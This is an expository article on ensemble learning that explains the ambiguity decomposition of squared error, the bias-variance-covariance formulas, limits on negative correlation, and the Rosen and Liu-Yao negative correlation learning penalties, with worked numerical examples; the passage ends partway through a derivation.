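# Negative correlation learning and the ambiguity decomposition of ensemble error

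## Why it matters whether predictors make the same errors

Negative correlation learning (NCL) trains several predictive models, usually neural networks, to make different errors. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, and a model lowers its penalty by moving its prediction away from the group's combined prediction. The method dates from the late 1990s, but the reasoning behind it is older. Averaging the models' predictions cancels part of their error only when the models err in different directions. The ambiguity decomposition, an exact identity from 1994, gives the amount that cancels for squared error.

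### Predictors and ensembles

A predictor is a function that takes an input and returns an output, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather readings, or a digit from an image of handwriting. Predicting a number is regression, and choosing among labels is classification. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters (in a neural network, the weights on its connections) to make a loss small on examples with known answers. For regression, the usual loss is squared error. If $f$ is the prediction and $t$ is the true value, the residual is $r = f - t$ and the squared error is $r^2$. A forecast of 22 degrees for a day that reached 20 has a residual of +2 and a squared error of 4.

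An ensemble combines the outputs of several predictors, called its members, into one. It commonly averages numerical outputs and decides labels by majority vote, returning the label that most members chose. In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) explain why the members should differ with an extreme example, in which a million copies of one estimator are no better than a single copy.

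### Bias and variance

A training set is only a sample, and a different sample would have produced a different predictor. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split a predictor's expected error along this line. Imagine training the same kind of network on many training sets of the same size and recording what each version predicts for one input. The bias is the gap between the mean of those predictions and the right answer. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own mean. With $E$ for the average over training sets,

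$$E[(f-t)^2] = (E[f]-t)^2 + E[(f-E[f])^2].$$

Noisy data contribute a further term that no predictor can remove.

Suppose the right answer is 20 and four training sets lead to predictions of 19, 21, 22 and 22. Their mean is 21, so the bias and its square are both 1. The squared distances from 21 are 4, 0, 1 and 1, so the variance is 1.5. The squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 4, and their mean is 2.5, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, illustrate this with a dartboard that has one dart per training set. Bias shifts the cluster of darts away from the bullseye, and variance spreads the darts out.

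Averaging reduces only the scatter among predictions. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004), a survey of ensemble techniques, gives the example of a network that has learned a sine wave from a few noisy points and is used to estimate sin(2), which is about 0.909. If the estimates from differently trained copies scatter around 0.909, the average of many estimates will be close to it. But if they scatter around a higher value, adding copies brings the average closer to that wrong value.

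### Covariance and correlation of errors

Covariance extends variance from one predictor's errors to those of a pair. To compute it, we subtract each predictor's mean residual from its residuals, multiply the two results for each input, and average the products. The covariance is positive when the predictors tend to overshoot on the same inputs and undershoot on the same inputs. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the error correlation, which runs from -1 to 1.

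Predictor A has residuals +2, -2, +2 and -2 on four inputs, so its mean residual is 0 and its mean squared error is 4. Each row of the table pairs A with a second predictor that is equally accurate on its own.

| Residuals of the second predictor | Covariance with A | Error correlation | Residuals of the average | Mean squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, -2, +2, -2 | 4 | 1 | +2, -2, +2, -2 | 4 |
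| +2, +2, -2, -2 | 0 | 0 | +2, 0, 0, -2 | 2 |
| -2, +2, -2, +2 | -4 | -1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The individual predictors have the same accuracy in every row, so the differences in the last column come entirely from which cases they get wrong.

### What averaging gains

The middle row is the smallest case of a general result. Let an ensemble have $M$ members with residuals $r_1, \dots, r_M$. The residual of the average is the average of the residuals, and squaring it gives

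$$E[\bar r^2] = \frac{1}{M^2}\Big(\sum_i E[r_i^2] + \sum_{i \neq j} E[r_i r_j]\Big).$$

If every member has mean squared error $\sigma^2$, the first sum is $M\sigma^2$. If the residuals also have zero mean and are uncorrelated, every product in the second sum averages to zero, and the ensemble's error is $M\sigma^2/M^2 = \sigma^2/M$. An ensemble of ten such members therefore has a tenth of the error of one member. If the members are identical, each of the $M(M-1)$ products averages to $\sigma^2$, the bracket equals $M^2\sigma^2$, and the ensemble's error is $\sigma^2$, the same as that of any member.

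Brown and colleagues (2005) credit this result, within machine learning, to the physicist Michael Perrone's 1993 doctoral thesis, which he dates to May of that year in *Pulling It All Together*, a workshop summary. The derivation already appears in *When Networks Disagree*, an October 1992 report by Perrone and his supervisor, Leon Cooper. They assume that the networks' errors are independent and have zero mean, and conclude that adding networks could "in principle" make the ensemble's error arbitrarily small.

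Perrone and Cooper did not expect this to happen in practice, and their experiment shows why. They trained twenty networks to recognise handwritten capital letters, starting each from different random weights. They then scored ensembles of increasing size with a measure that penalised errors ten times as heavily as refusals to answer. The score improved strikingly when they went from one network to two, but levelled off after six or eight. They interpret the point where it levelled off as the number of distinct networks in the collection, and they advise discarding near-duplicates.

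Averaging can also make an estimate worse. For example, someone might estimate a bell curve from a sample many times, leaving out a different data point each time. The average of those curves is, in expectation, a worse estimate than a single curve fitted to the full sample. The estimates share nearly all their data, so their errors are strongly correlated, and the errors also have a nonzero mean.

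Most real ensembles lie between the extremes. If every pair of members has the same error correlation $\rho$, and the residuals still have zero mean, the formula above becomes

$$E[\bar r^2] = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big).$$

Only the second part shrinks as members join. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, eight members reduce the error to 1.55, compared with 0.5 if they were uncorrelated, and no number of members brings it below 1.2. The same effect can be expressed as an effective number of members, $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a mathematics competition for AI systems, applies this formula to repeated attempts by one language model at the same problem. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and the effective number never exceeds about 3.3, however many attempts the model makes. The formula is exact for the variance of an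 average and only a rule of thumb for votes, but this limit is still a useful warning. The paper also reports that prompting the model to use different reasoning strategies across attempts, which should have made the errors less alike, did not work.

A formula that the 2005 paper takes from Ueda and Nakano (1996) drops the assumption of zero mean:

$$E[(\bar f - t)^2] = \overline{\text{bias}}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{var}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\overline{\text{cov}}.$$

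The bars stand for averages over the members, or over pairs of members for the covariance. The expectation is now over training sets, whereas Perrone and Cooper averaged over held-out inputs, but the algebra is much the same. Four members with an average bias of 1, variance of 4 and covariance of 1 have an expected error of 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75, against 5 for a single member with that bias and variance. As Brown and colleagues point out, Harry Markowitz used an equivalent decomposition in 1952 for investment portfolios, where the benefit of holding many assets also depends on whether they fall together.

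### Votes

Class labels can't be averaged, so in classification errors cancel through majority voting. Suppose 21 predictors are each wrong on 30% of cases, independently. The majority is wrong only when at least 11 of them are wrong, which happens in about 2.6% of cases. If the 21 are copies of one predictor, the majority is wrong in 30% of cases. Brown and colleagues set out this binomial argument, which goes back to Hansen and Salamon in 1990, in their 2004 survey. They add that full independence is too strong an assumption ever to hold in practice.

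Language models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. When models failed on a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same weight as the best one, which can make a vote lose to the best model even without shared errors. But independent errors would be unlikely to produce 87% agreement on the wrong option. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a statistical model, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks, to show that if errors depend positively on one another, some error remains however large the committee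 grows.

### Implicit and explicit ways to obtain differing members

The 2004 survey by Brown and colleagues divides methods for making ensemble members differ into implicit and explicit ones. Implicit methods rely on chance. The builder gives each network its own random starting weights or its own random resample of the training data (bagging), and never measures whether the members differ. Explicit methods deliberately make the members differ. Boosting, for instance, trains members one after another and gives each new member more of the examples that earlier members got wrong.

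A penalty in the loss is also explicit. Member $i$ then minimises

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_i - t)^2 + \lambda R_i,$$

where $R_i$ measures how closely the member goes along with the others, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. At $\lambda = 0$ each member trains as if it were alone. NCL is a method of this type, and its variants differ mainly in the choice of $R_i$.

Opinion about the implicit methods has reversed since the survey appeared in 2004. The survey described random starting weights as the least effective source of diversity, because small networks had reached much the same solution from different starts. For deep networks, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, describe random initialisation as the main source of diversity. They describe resampling as often harmful, because it gives each member less data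 and deep networks are sensitive to that. They consider the diversity from random initialisation often sufficient, and write that explicit terms in the loss can help but that whether large models need them is debated.

Wood and colleagues argue against maximising diversity, because more diversity lowers the ensemble's expected loss only if the members' bias and variance stay the same. A change in training that alters bias, variance or diversity will usually alter the other two.

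### A fixed model and its checker

The cases above all combine the predictors' outputs in an average or a vote. Shared errors also matter when one model checks another and their outputs are not combined. Here, the fixed model is already trained and its parameters no longer change, while a second model, the checker, classifies each of its outputs as right or wrong. The checker can attach an alarm to an answer, but the final answer is always the fixed model's.

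Such a pair can fail in two ways. The checker can accept a wrong answer from the fixed model, which is a missed error, or object to a correct one, which is a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers that score language models' answers, mostly as a training signal. It counts acceptance as the positive outcome, so its "false positive" is a missed error and its "false negative" is a false alarm. The two rates can differ widely. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

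The rates also depend on which model produced the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without a reference answer that recognised 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing them grew stronger. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) accordingly treats the chance of missing an error as specific to each case. A checker can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still accept the mistakes its partner tends to make, so the paper calls for measuring it against the partner's errors.

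Error correlation also matters when a checker monitors a fixed model, but the $1/M$ result doesn't apply because the predictions aren't averaged, so their errors can't cancel. One simple checker is a second predictor for the same task, with an alarm whenever its answer differs from the fixed model's. If the second predictor has learned the same mistakes, it will agree with the fixed model when both are wrong, and no alarm will sound. A diversity penalty might help, but any disagreement where the fixed model is right produces a false alarm.

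One question about diversity penalties is how much they reduce each member's accuracy. The reduction can be large. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ more than doubled the spread among the members, but the members' own higher losses offset between 93% and 106% of the added spread. A second question is whether such a penalty still helps when training can change only the checker, not the model it checks.

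## 1994 to 1996: the ambiguity decomposition of squared error

The $1/M$ result assumes uncorrelated errors with zero mean, which real predictors rarely have. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that requires neither condition. For any input and any member predictions, the ensemble's squared error exactly equals the average squared error of its members minus their ambiguity, which is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from the ensemble's prediction.

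### The identity and its proof

Let member $i$ predict $f_i$ with weight $w_i$. Krogh and Vedelsby think of the weight as the belief in that network, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The ensemble predicts the weighted mean $\bar f = \sum_i w_i f_i$, which is the plain average when all $M$ members have weight $1/M$.

Because the weights sum to one, the ensemble's residual is the weighted mean of the members' residuals: $\bar r = \bar f - t = \sum_i w_i r_i$. The target also cancels from the distance between a member and the ensemble, so $f_i - \bar f = r_i - \bar r$. The ambiguity is then

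$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar f)^2 &= \sum_i w_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 \\
&= \sum_i w_i r_i^2 - 2\bar r \sum_i w_i r_i + \bar r^2 \sum_i w_i \\
&= \sum_i w_i r_i^2 - 2\bar r^2 + \bar r^2 \\
&= \sum_i w_i r_i^2 - \bar r^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line multiplies out the square. The third replaces $\sum_i w_i r_i$ with $\bar r$ and $\sum_i w_i$ with 1. Moving $\bar r^2$ to the left gives the identity:

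$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \sum_i w_i (f_i - t)^2 - \sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

The derivation makes no statistical assumptions. The target can be a noisy measurement, and the members can be any kind of predictor, trained together or separately. Averaging both sides over many inputs gives the same relation between the ensemble's expected error, the members' expected errors and the expected ambiguity.

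*Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes that the algebra is the same as in the bias-variance decomposition, with the members of one ensemble in place of the imagined training sets. In the earlier example, the predictions were 19, 21, 22 and 22, and the right answer was 20. If these predictions come from four members instead of four training sets, the mean squared error of 2.5 is the average member error, the variance of 1.5 is the ambiguity, and the squared bias of 1 is the ensemble's error.

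Two more cases, both with a target of 10 and equal weights, show what the identity promises.

| Predictions | Squared errors | Average member error | Ensemble prediction | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 4, 1, 16 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 10, 13, 13 | 0, 9, 9 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

Ambiguity is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it can't be negative, and the ensemble's squared error can't exceed the weighted average of its members' errors. Krogh and Vedelsby credit this inequality, for equal weights, to earlier writers, including Perrone and Cooper, and add that the gap between the two errors is exactly the ambiguity.

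The decomposition compares the ensemble's error with the average error of its members, not with the error of the best member. In the second row, the ensemble's error of 4 is lower than the average of 6, but the member that predicted 10 made no error. In the first row, the ensemble only ties with the member that predicted 11. Nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input, and it may be a different one each time.

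### Conditions on the loss and the combination

The identity requires squared error and a weighted mean. Wood and colleagues complain that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work.

The decomposition can fail if the ensemble doesn't return the mean of its members or if the loss isn't squared error. For example, if the members predict 10, 13 and 13 and the true value is 10, the median is 13 and its squared error is 9, which is worse than the members' average of 6. The members' average squared distance from the median is 3, and subtracting that from 6 gives 3 instead of 9. With the mean and absolute error, the members' errors are 0, 3 and 3, which average 2. The ensemble predicts 12, which is also off by 2, so the disagreement doesn't reduce the error. Some other losses have their own identities, usually with a different way of combining the members, and classification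 depends on these.

The proof of the identity requires only that the weights sum to one. Non-negative weights ensure that the ambiguity is never below zero, so the ensemble's error cannot exceed the weighted average error. Suppose the target is 10 and predictions of 8 and 11 have weights of 2 and -1. The ensemble predicts 5 and has an error of 25. The weighted average error is $2 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 7$ and the ambiguity is $2 \times 9 - 1 \times 36 = -18$. The identity still holds, since $7 + 18 = 25$, but the ensemble's error is larger than the weighted average error.

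### Uses of ambiguity without labels

We need the right answer, or label, to compute a member's error, but only the predictions to compute the ambiguity. In the first row of the table, the distances of -3, 0 and 3 are calculated from the three predictions and their mean, without the target. Labels are often expensive while unlabelled inputs are plentiful, so we can usually measure ambiguity far more precisely than error. Most of the 1994 paper is about how to exploit this.

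The decomposition can be used to estimate the ensemble's error on new data. Each network is trained without some of the labelled examples, with different ones held out for each network, and its error on the held-out examples estimates its error on new data. The weighted average of these estimates, minus the ambiguity measured on unlabelled inputs, estimates the ensemble's error. Every labelled example can still be used for training, because an example held out from one network can train the others.

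The decomposition can also be used to choose the weights. Krogh and Vedelsby show that at the best weights, the error of every member with a non-zero weight equals the ensemble's error plus that member's average squared distance from the ensemble. A member that is too inaccurate, or too similar to the rest, gets a weight of zero.

Two members are enough to see how this works. Let their mean squared errors be 4 and 6, and let $d$ be the mean squared difference between their predictions. If the better member has weight $w$, the ambiguity is $w(1-w)d$ and the ensemble's error is

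$$4w + 6(1-w) - w(1-w)d.$$

Uncorrelated zero-mean errors would give $d = 10$. The ensemble error is then lowest at $w = 0.6$, where it is 2.4, slightly better than the 2.5 from equal weights. The condition holds because the better member's average squared distance from the ensemble is 1.6 and the other's is 3.6, so $4 - 1.6$ and $6 - 3.6$ both equal 2.4. If $d$ is 2 or less, the best choice is $w = 1$, and the weaker member gets no weight even though it is still right on some inputs where the better one is wrong. Only the 4 and the 6 require labels. For larger ensembles, Krogh and Vedelsby find the weights by quadratic optimisation, using the average product of each pair of members' predictions, which also needs no labels.

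If the error estimates are right, an ensemble weighted in this way does at least as well as its best single member, because the weighting could give that member all the weight. But the estimates are never exact. In the 1995 follow-up *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh point out that choosing the weights to minimise an estimate of the ensemble's error makes that estimate biased. They expect this bias to be small in large ensembles.

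The third use is active learning, which means choosing which inputs are worth labelling. Since the ensemble's squared error is never negative, the identity implies that the average member error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Members that predict 8, 11 and 14 have an average squared error of at least 6, whatever the right answer is. But three members that all predict 13 when the answer is 10 have no ambiguity and a squared error of 9 each, so agreement is no evidence that they are right. High ambiguity doesn't prove that the ensemble is wrong either, because its mean may still be correct.

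Krogh and Vedelsby tested the idea on five networks learning a square wave, a function that jumps back and forth between two values. Training began with a single example. In the active runs, each new example was the input with the largest ambiguity among 800 random candidates, and in the passive runs it was a random input. They ran each method 40 times, with training sets of up to 50 examples. The active runs reached a significantly lower error, and their results varied less. However, one function of one variable is a very easy test, and networks trained on so few examples can be expected to disagree most where there are no training examples.

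### The square-wave experiment with held-out data

Krogh and Vedelsby wanted to raise the ambiguity to lower the ensemble's error, provided the individual errors didn't increase: "We want the networks to disagree!" Their method, which also supplies the error estimate, was to hold out different examples from each network so that each trained on different data. A network trained on fewer examples will usually be less accurate, but they conjectured that with a suitable number of held-out examples, the ambiguity would grow by more than the members' errors.

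They trained five identical networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, on 200 random examples of the square wave. Each network held out $K$ of the examples. With $K = 40$, each network trains on 160 examples and the five held-out sets need not overlap. They measured the actual error and ambiguity on 1,000 random inputs, weighted the networks equally, and averaged the results of 12 runs for each value of $K$.

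The error at $K = 40$ was the same as at $K = 0$. They take this as support for the conjecture "in a weaker form", since the extra ambiguity offset the loss of training data but did not reduce the error further. They also admit that the curve could take almost any form in their many other experiments, with the error at $K = 0$ sometimes above and sometimes below the error at $K = 40$, and that they did not yet know when holding out data would help.

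The analysis included only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks converged, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Without that rule, the error at $K = 0$ would have been much higher, because none of the networks converged in about half of the runs without held-out data. This seldom happened in runs with held-out data. The published curve therefore leaves out what may have been the largest effect in the experiment.

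The other two results were clearer. The estimated ensemble error agreed well with the measured error, and weights chosen by the method above performed noticeably better than equal weights.

Sollich and Krogh later worked out when holding out data should help, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The ensemble members are linear predictors, each trained on a random part of a noisy data set with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits overfitting. In a very large ensemble, holding out data helps if the weight decay is smaller than the variance of the noise. The members then overfit in different ways, and averaging removes much of the resulting error. In one example, the noise variance is 0.2, the weight decay is 0.05 and there are as many examples as input variables. The best fraction to hold out, by their formula, is about 27%. With a weight decay of 0.3, holding out any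 data makes the ensemble worse.

Randomness in training matters too. In an ensemble of ten, enough randomness makes the members differ on their own, so holding out data to make them differ is wasteful. These effects fit the inconsistency of 1994 fairly well, since changing the set-up alters both how much the networks overfit and how random their training is. Sollich and Krogh expected most of their conclusions to carry over to nonlinear models, at least qualitatively.

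In their model, when training adds no randomness, a very large ensemble with the best held-out fraction only matches a single predictor trained on all the data with the best weight decay. When training is random, the ensemble beats that predictor because it averages out the randomness.

### Bias, variance and covariance

The identity describes one trained ensemble. To find the expected error before training, we average over training sets. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived the formula for this average, given earlier, which has terms for bias, variance and covariance. The first term is the squared bias of the ensemble, and the other two add up to its variance. They also include a term for noise in the data, which we omit here. With equal weights, the ensemble's variance is $1/M^2$ times a sum over all $M^2$ ordered pairs of members. $M$ of these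 pair a member with itself and contribute its variance, and the other $M(M-1)$ contribute covariances. The average variance therefore has weight $1/M$, and the average covariance has weight $1 - 1/M$.

In machine learning, Meir (1994) had already split the variance of an ensemble of $K$ estimators into a part that shrinks as $1/K$ and a part due to covariance. In *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*, he suggested making the estimators as weakly correlated as possible.

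Suppose an ensemble averages two members and the target is 10. Over many training sets, the first member predicts 8 on average and the second predicts 14. Each has a variance of 3, and their covariance is 1. The ensemble predicts 11 on average, so its squared bias is 1. Its variance is $\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 2$, so its expected error is $1 + 2 = 3$. The members' individual expected errors are $4 + 3 = 7$ and $16 + 3 = 19$.

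Much of the improvement here comes from the biases of -2 and +4 largely cancelling. Wood and colleagues stress that the bias in this formula is the ensemble's. The members' squared biases average 10, while the ensemble's squared bias is 1, and they call the difference of 9 the disparity. The disparity is zero when all the members are of the same kind, for instance networks of one architecture that differ only in their data and random starting weights. Such members have the same average prediction, so they have no opposite biases to cancel, and averaging reduces only variance.

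### Why ambiguity and member error rise together

Although the ambiguity is subtracted, pushing the members apart does not necessarily reduce the ensemble error. If the outer two of the table's predictions of 8, 11 and 14 move to 5 and 17, the ambiguity rises from 6 to 24, but the average member error also rises, from 7 to 25. The ensemble still predicts 11, and its error remains 1.

Brown and colleagues give the general form of this exchange in their 2005 paper. They put the ambiguity decomposition inside the expectation over training sets and compare it with Ueda and Nakano's formula. With equal weights, the two sides of the subtraction become

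$$E\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2\Big] = (E[\bar f]-t)^2 + \Omega,$$

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2\Big] = \Omega - \text{var}(\bar f),$$

where the shared term is

$$\Omega = \overline{\text{var}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \big(E[f_i] - E[\bar f]\big)^2.$$

$\Omega$ is the members' average variance plus the average squared distance of their mean predictions from the ensemble's mean prediction. It measures how widely the members' predictions scatter, over all training sets, around the ensemble's mean prediction. This scatter increases the members' average error and the ambiguity by the same amount, so subtracting the second equation from the first cancels $\Omega$ and leaves the ensemble's squared bias and variance.

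The two members with mean predictions of 8 and 14 have $\Omega = 3 + 9 = 12$. Their average error is $1 + 12 = 13$, their expected ambiguity is $12 - 2 = 10$, and the difference is the ensemble's error of 3. There are two quite different ways to raise the ambiguity from there:

| Change | $\Omega$ | Average member error | Expected ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
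| Mean predictions move to 6 and 16 | 28 | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| Covariance falls from 1 to -1 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 2 |

Moving the mean predictions apart more than doubles the ambiguity but doesn't reduce the ensemble's error. Lowering the covariance adds only one unit of ambiguity, but it reduces the ensemble's error by the same amount because the members' own variances and biases haven't changed. So we learn little about an ensemble from its ambiguity unless we also know how much its members' own errors rose to produce it. The 1994 paper ends by advising that members should generalise well individually and otherwise disagree as much as possible. The shared term shows how much this advice depends on the members generalising well.

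Wood and colleagues observed both patterns in ensembles of regression trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, on California house prices. When they added trees of a fixed depth, the average bias and variance stayed constant, and the growth in diversity (the expected ambiguity) accounted for the whole improvement. When they kept the number of trees at ten and made them deeper, bias, variance and diversity all changed. Adding members is therefore a safe way to gain diversity, but changing them involves a trade-off. That trade-off applies to the penalties that researchers began to build on these formulas in 1996, because they change the members.

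### The limit on negative correlation

Lower covariance is the useful kind of change, and it can go only so far. The earlier formula for equally correlated predictors, rearranged, gives their average a variance of $\sigma^2(1 + (M-1)\rho)/M$. A variance can't be negative, so

$$\rho \ge -\frac{1}{M-1}.$$

Two predictors can have a correlation of -1, but three can reach only -0.5, five -0.25 and ten about -0.11. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved this limit in *About “Correlations”* (1937), which also gives it a geometric form. Each variable is an arrow, and the correlation of two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Three arrows can't all be more than 120 degrees apart, so their correlations can't all be below -0.5. The variables reach the limit when their deviations from their means always sum to zero. De Finetti adds that infinitely many variables can't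 all be equally and negatively correlated.

If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the same limit applies to their average. Aldridge proves this in the blog post *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* and illustrates the limit with a stick broken at random into three pieces. When one piece is longer than expected, the others tend to be shorter, and each pair of lengths has a correlation of exactly -0.5. He concludes that negative correlation among three or more estimates is hardly worth pursuing, because it must weaken as their number grows.

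For ensembles this conclusion seems too pessimistic. As $M$ increases, the correlation per pair gets weaker but the number of pairs grows, and at the limit the variance of the average is zero for any $M$. Ten uncorrelated members leave a tenth of the variance of one. A correlation of -0.05, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a small sample, leaves 5.5%, and -0.11 leaves almost nothing. Negative correlation does not reduce a bias that the members share, since the correlation here is between deviations from their own means.

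The limit can be tighter when each prediction is simply right or wrong. Pinelis (2022), in *What Intraclass Covariance Structures Can Symmetric Bernoulli Random Variables Have?*, considers variables that take each of two values half the time, like predictors that are wrong in half the cases. For an even number of them the limit is still $-1/(M-1)$, but for an odd number it is $-1/M$. Three such predictors can't have a pairwise correlation below $-1/3$ on average, because in every case at least two of them must be right together or wrong together.

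## From 1996: penalties that make members' errors differ

When networks train separately, each one's loss contains only its own residual, so nothing in training acts to lower the covariance between their errors. Rosen (1996), in *Ensemble learning using decorrelated neural networks*, added a term to the loss that penalizes correlation between the networks' errors. According to Brown and colleagues, this was the first learning algorithm to use the correlation between networks explicitly. Yong Liu and Xin Yao soon developed it into NCL, using a penalty they chose as a heuristic. It was several years before anyone noticed that their penalty was the 1994 ambiguity term in different notation.

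### Rosen's penalty: one network after another

Rosen trained the networks in sequence. The first minimises ordinary squared error, and network $i$ then minimises

$$e_i = \tfrac12(f_i-t)^2 + \lambda\,(f_i-t)\sum_{j<i}(f_j-t).$$

The second term multiplies the new network's residual by the sum of the earlier networks' residuals. It is positive when the new network errs in the same direction as the earlier ones on balance, and negative when it errs in the opposite direction. The earlier networks have finished training, so their residuals are fixed.

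We can see what this loss does by completing the square. With $S$ for the sum of the earlier residuals and $r_i$ for the new one,

$$\tfrac12 r_i^2 + \lambda r_i S = \tfrac12(r_i+\lambda S)^2 - \tfrac12\lambda^2S^2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the new network, so minimising Rosen's loss is ordinary regression on an altered target, $t-\lambda S$. Suppose the true value is 20 and the first network predicts 22. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the second network trains towards 19, and if it reaches that target, the average of the two is 20.5. The residuals now add up to 1, so a third network trains towards 19.5, and if it also reaches its target, the average of all three is about 20.2.

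Each later network is trained to be slightly wrong in a way that compensates for the errors of the networks before it. The first network trains without a penalty and never adapts to its successors. A checker trained alongside a fixed model would be in the second network's position, adapting to a model that does not adapt to it.

### Liu and Yao: all networks at once

Liu and Yao trained the members in parallel, starting with a 1997 paper. In *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999), they explain that networks trained at the same time can interact, and each can specialise in a different part of the data. In *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), they also aim for negatively correlated errors, a more ambitious goal than unbiased networks with uncorrelated errors. Negatively correlated errors can cancel faster than the $1/M$ result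 allows.

They tried several penalties. The one that became standard replaces the true value in Rosen's product with the ensemble's current prediction:

$$e_i = \tfrac12(f_i-t)^2 + \lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\neq i}(f_j-\bar f).$$

The predictions 8, 11 and 14 from the earlier table deviate from their mean by -3, 0 and 3. The first member's penalty is $-3 \times (0+3) = -9$, which is minus the square of its deviation. The same is true for every member, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The other members' deviations therefore sum to $-(f_i-\bar f)$, and the penalty equals $-(f_i-\bar f)^2$. A member lowers its penalty by moving away from the ensemble's prediction in either direction. The true value no longer appears in the penalty, but it is still part of the loss.

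Training a network by gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Here Liu and Yao made an assumption: the ensemble's prediction $\bar f$ stays constant while one member's prediction $f_i$ changes. The derivative is then

$$\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial f_i} = (f_i-t)+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}(f_j-\bar f) = (f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f).$$

The whole algorithm follows from this expression. For each training example:

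1. Every network computes its prediction, and the program averages the predictions to get $\bar f$.
2. For each network, the program computes $g_i = (f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)$.
3. It changes each weight $w$ in network $i$ by $-\alpha\, g_i\, \partial f_i/\partial w$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.
4. It moves on to the next example, and passes through the training set as many times as the user has chosen.

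After training, the ensemble returns the plain average. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to compute these weight changes, uses the residual $f_i-t$ in place of $g_i$, so an existing training program needs very little change. However, the networks must train together, because computing $\bar f$ requires a prediction from every one of them.

Liu and Yao tested the method on the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic sequence that researchers often use to compare forecasting methods, and on decisions about Australian credit card applications. They reported that it performed well on new data in both tests.

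### Dropping the assumption

Liu and Yao's derivation assumes that $\bar f$ stays constant when $f_i$ changes, which is false because $f_i$ is part of the average. In an ensemble of five, raising one prediction by 1 raises $\bar f$ by 0.2. They also apply the assumption inconsistently, because their last step uses the fact that deviations from the mean sum to zero, which needn't be true of deviations from a constant. If they had first rewritten the penalty as $-(f_i-\bar f)^2$ and then held $\bar f$ constant, the penalty gradient would have been twice as large.

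Brown and Wyatt (2003), in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods*, removed the assumption and found the ambiguity decomposition underneath. Brown and colleagues set out the full argument in 2005. When $\bar f$ may move, a small change in $f_i$ alters the distance $f_i-\bar f$ by only $1-1/M$ of that change. Writing $\gamma$ for the penalty's strength, they get

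$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f_i}\Big[\tfrac12(f_i-t)^2-\gamma(f_i-\bar f)^2\Big] = (f_i-t)-2\gamma\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)(f_i-\bar f).$$

This is Liu and Yao's gradient with $\lambda = 2\gamma(1-1/M)$, so the false assumption only changed the penalty's scale. The scale matters when reading the literature, because a $\gamma$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.8 with five members and about 0.92 with twelve.

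We can also reach the same gradient from the other end, starting with the ambiguity decomposition. If we attach a weight to the ambiguity, and halve everything to keep the derivatives tidy, we have a single loss for the whole ensemble:

$$L = \frac1M\sum_j\tfrac12(f_j-t)^2-\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_j\tfrac12(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

Now change $f_i$ and let $\bar f$ move with it. The first sum contributes $(f_i-t)/M$. In the second sum, $f_i$ appears directly in its own term and also, through $\bar f$, in every term. The contributions through $\bar f$ are proportional to the sum of all the deviations from the mean, which is zero, so only the direct one remains:

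$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \frac1M\Big[(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)\Big].$$

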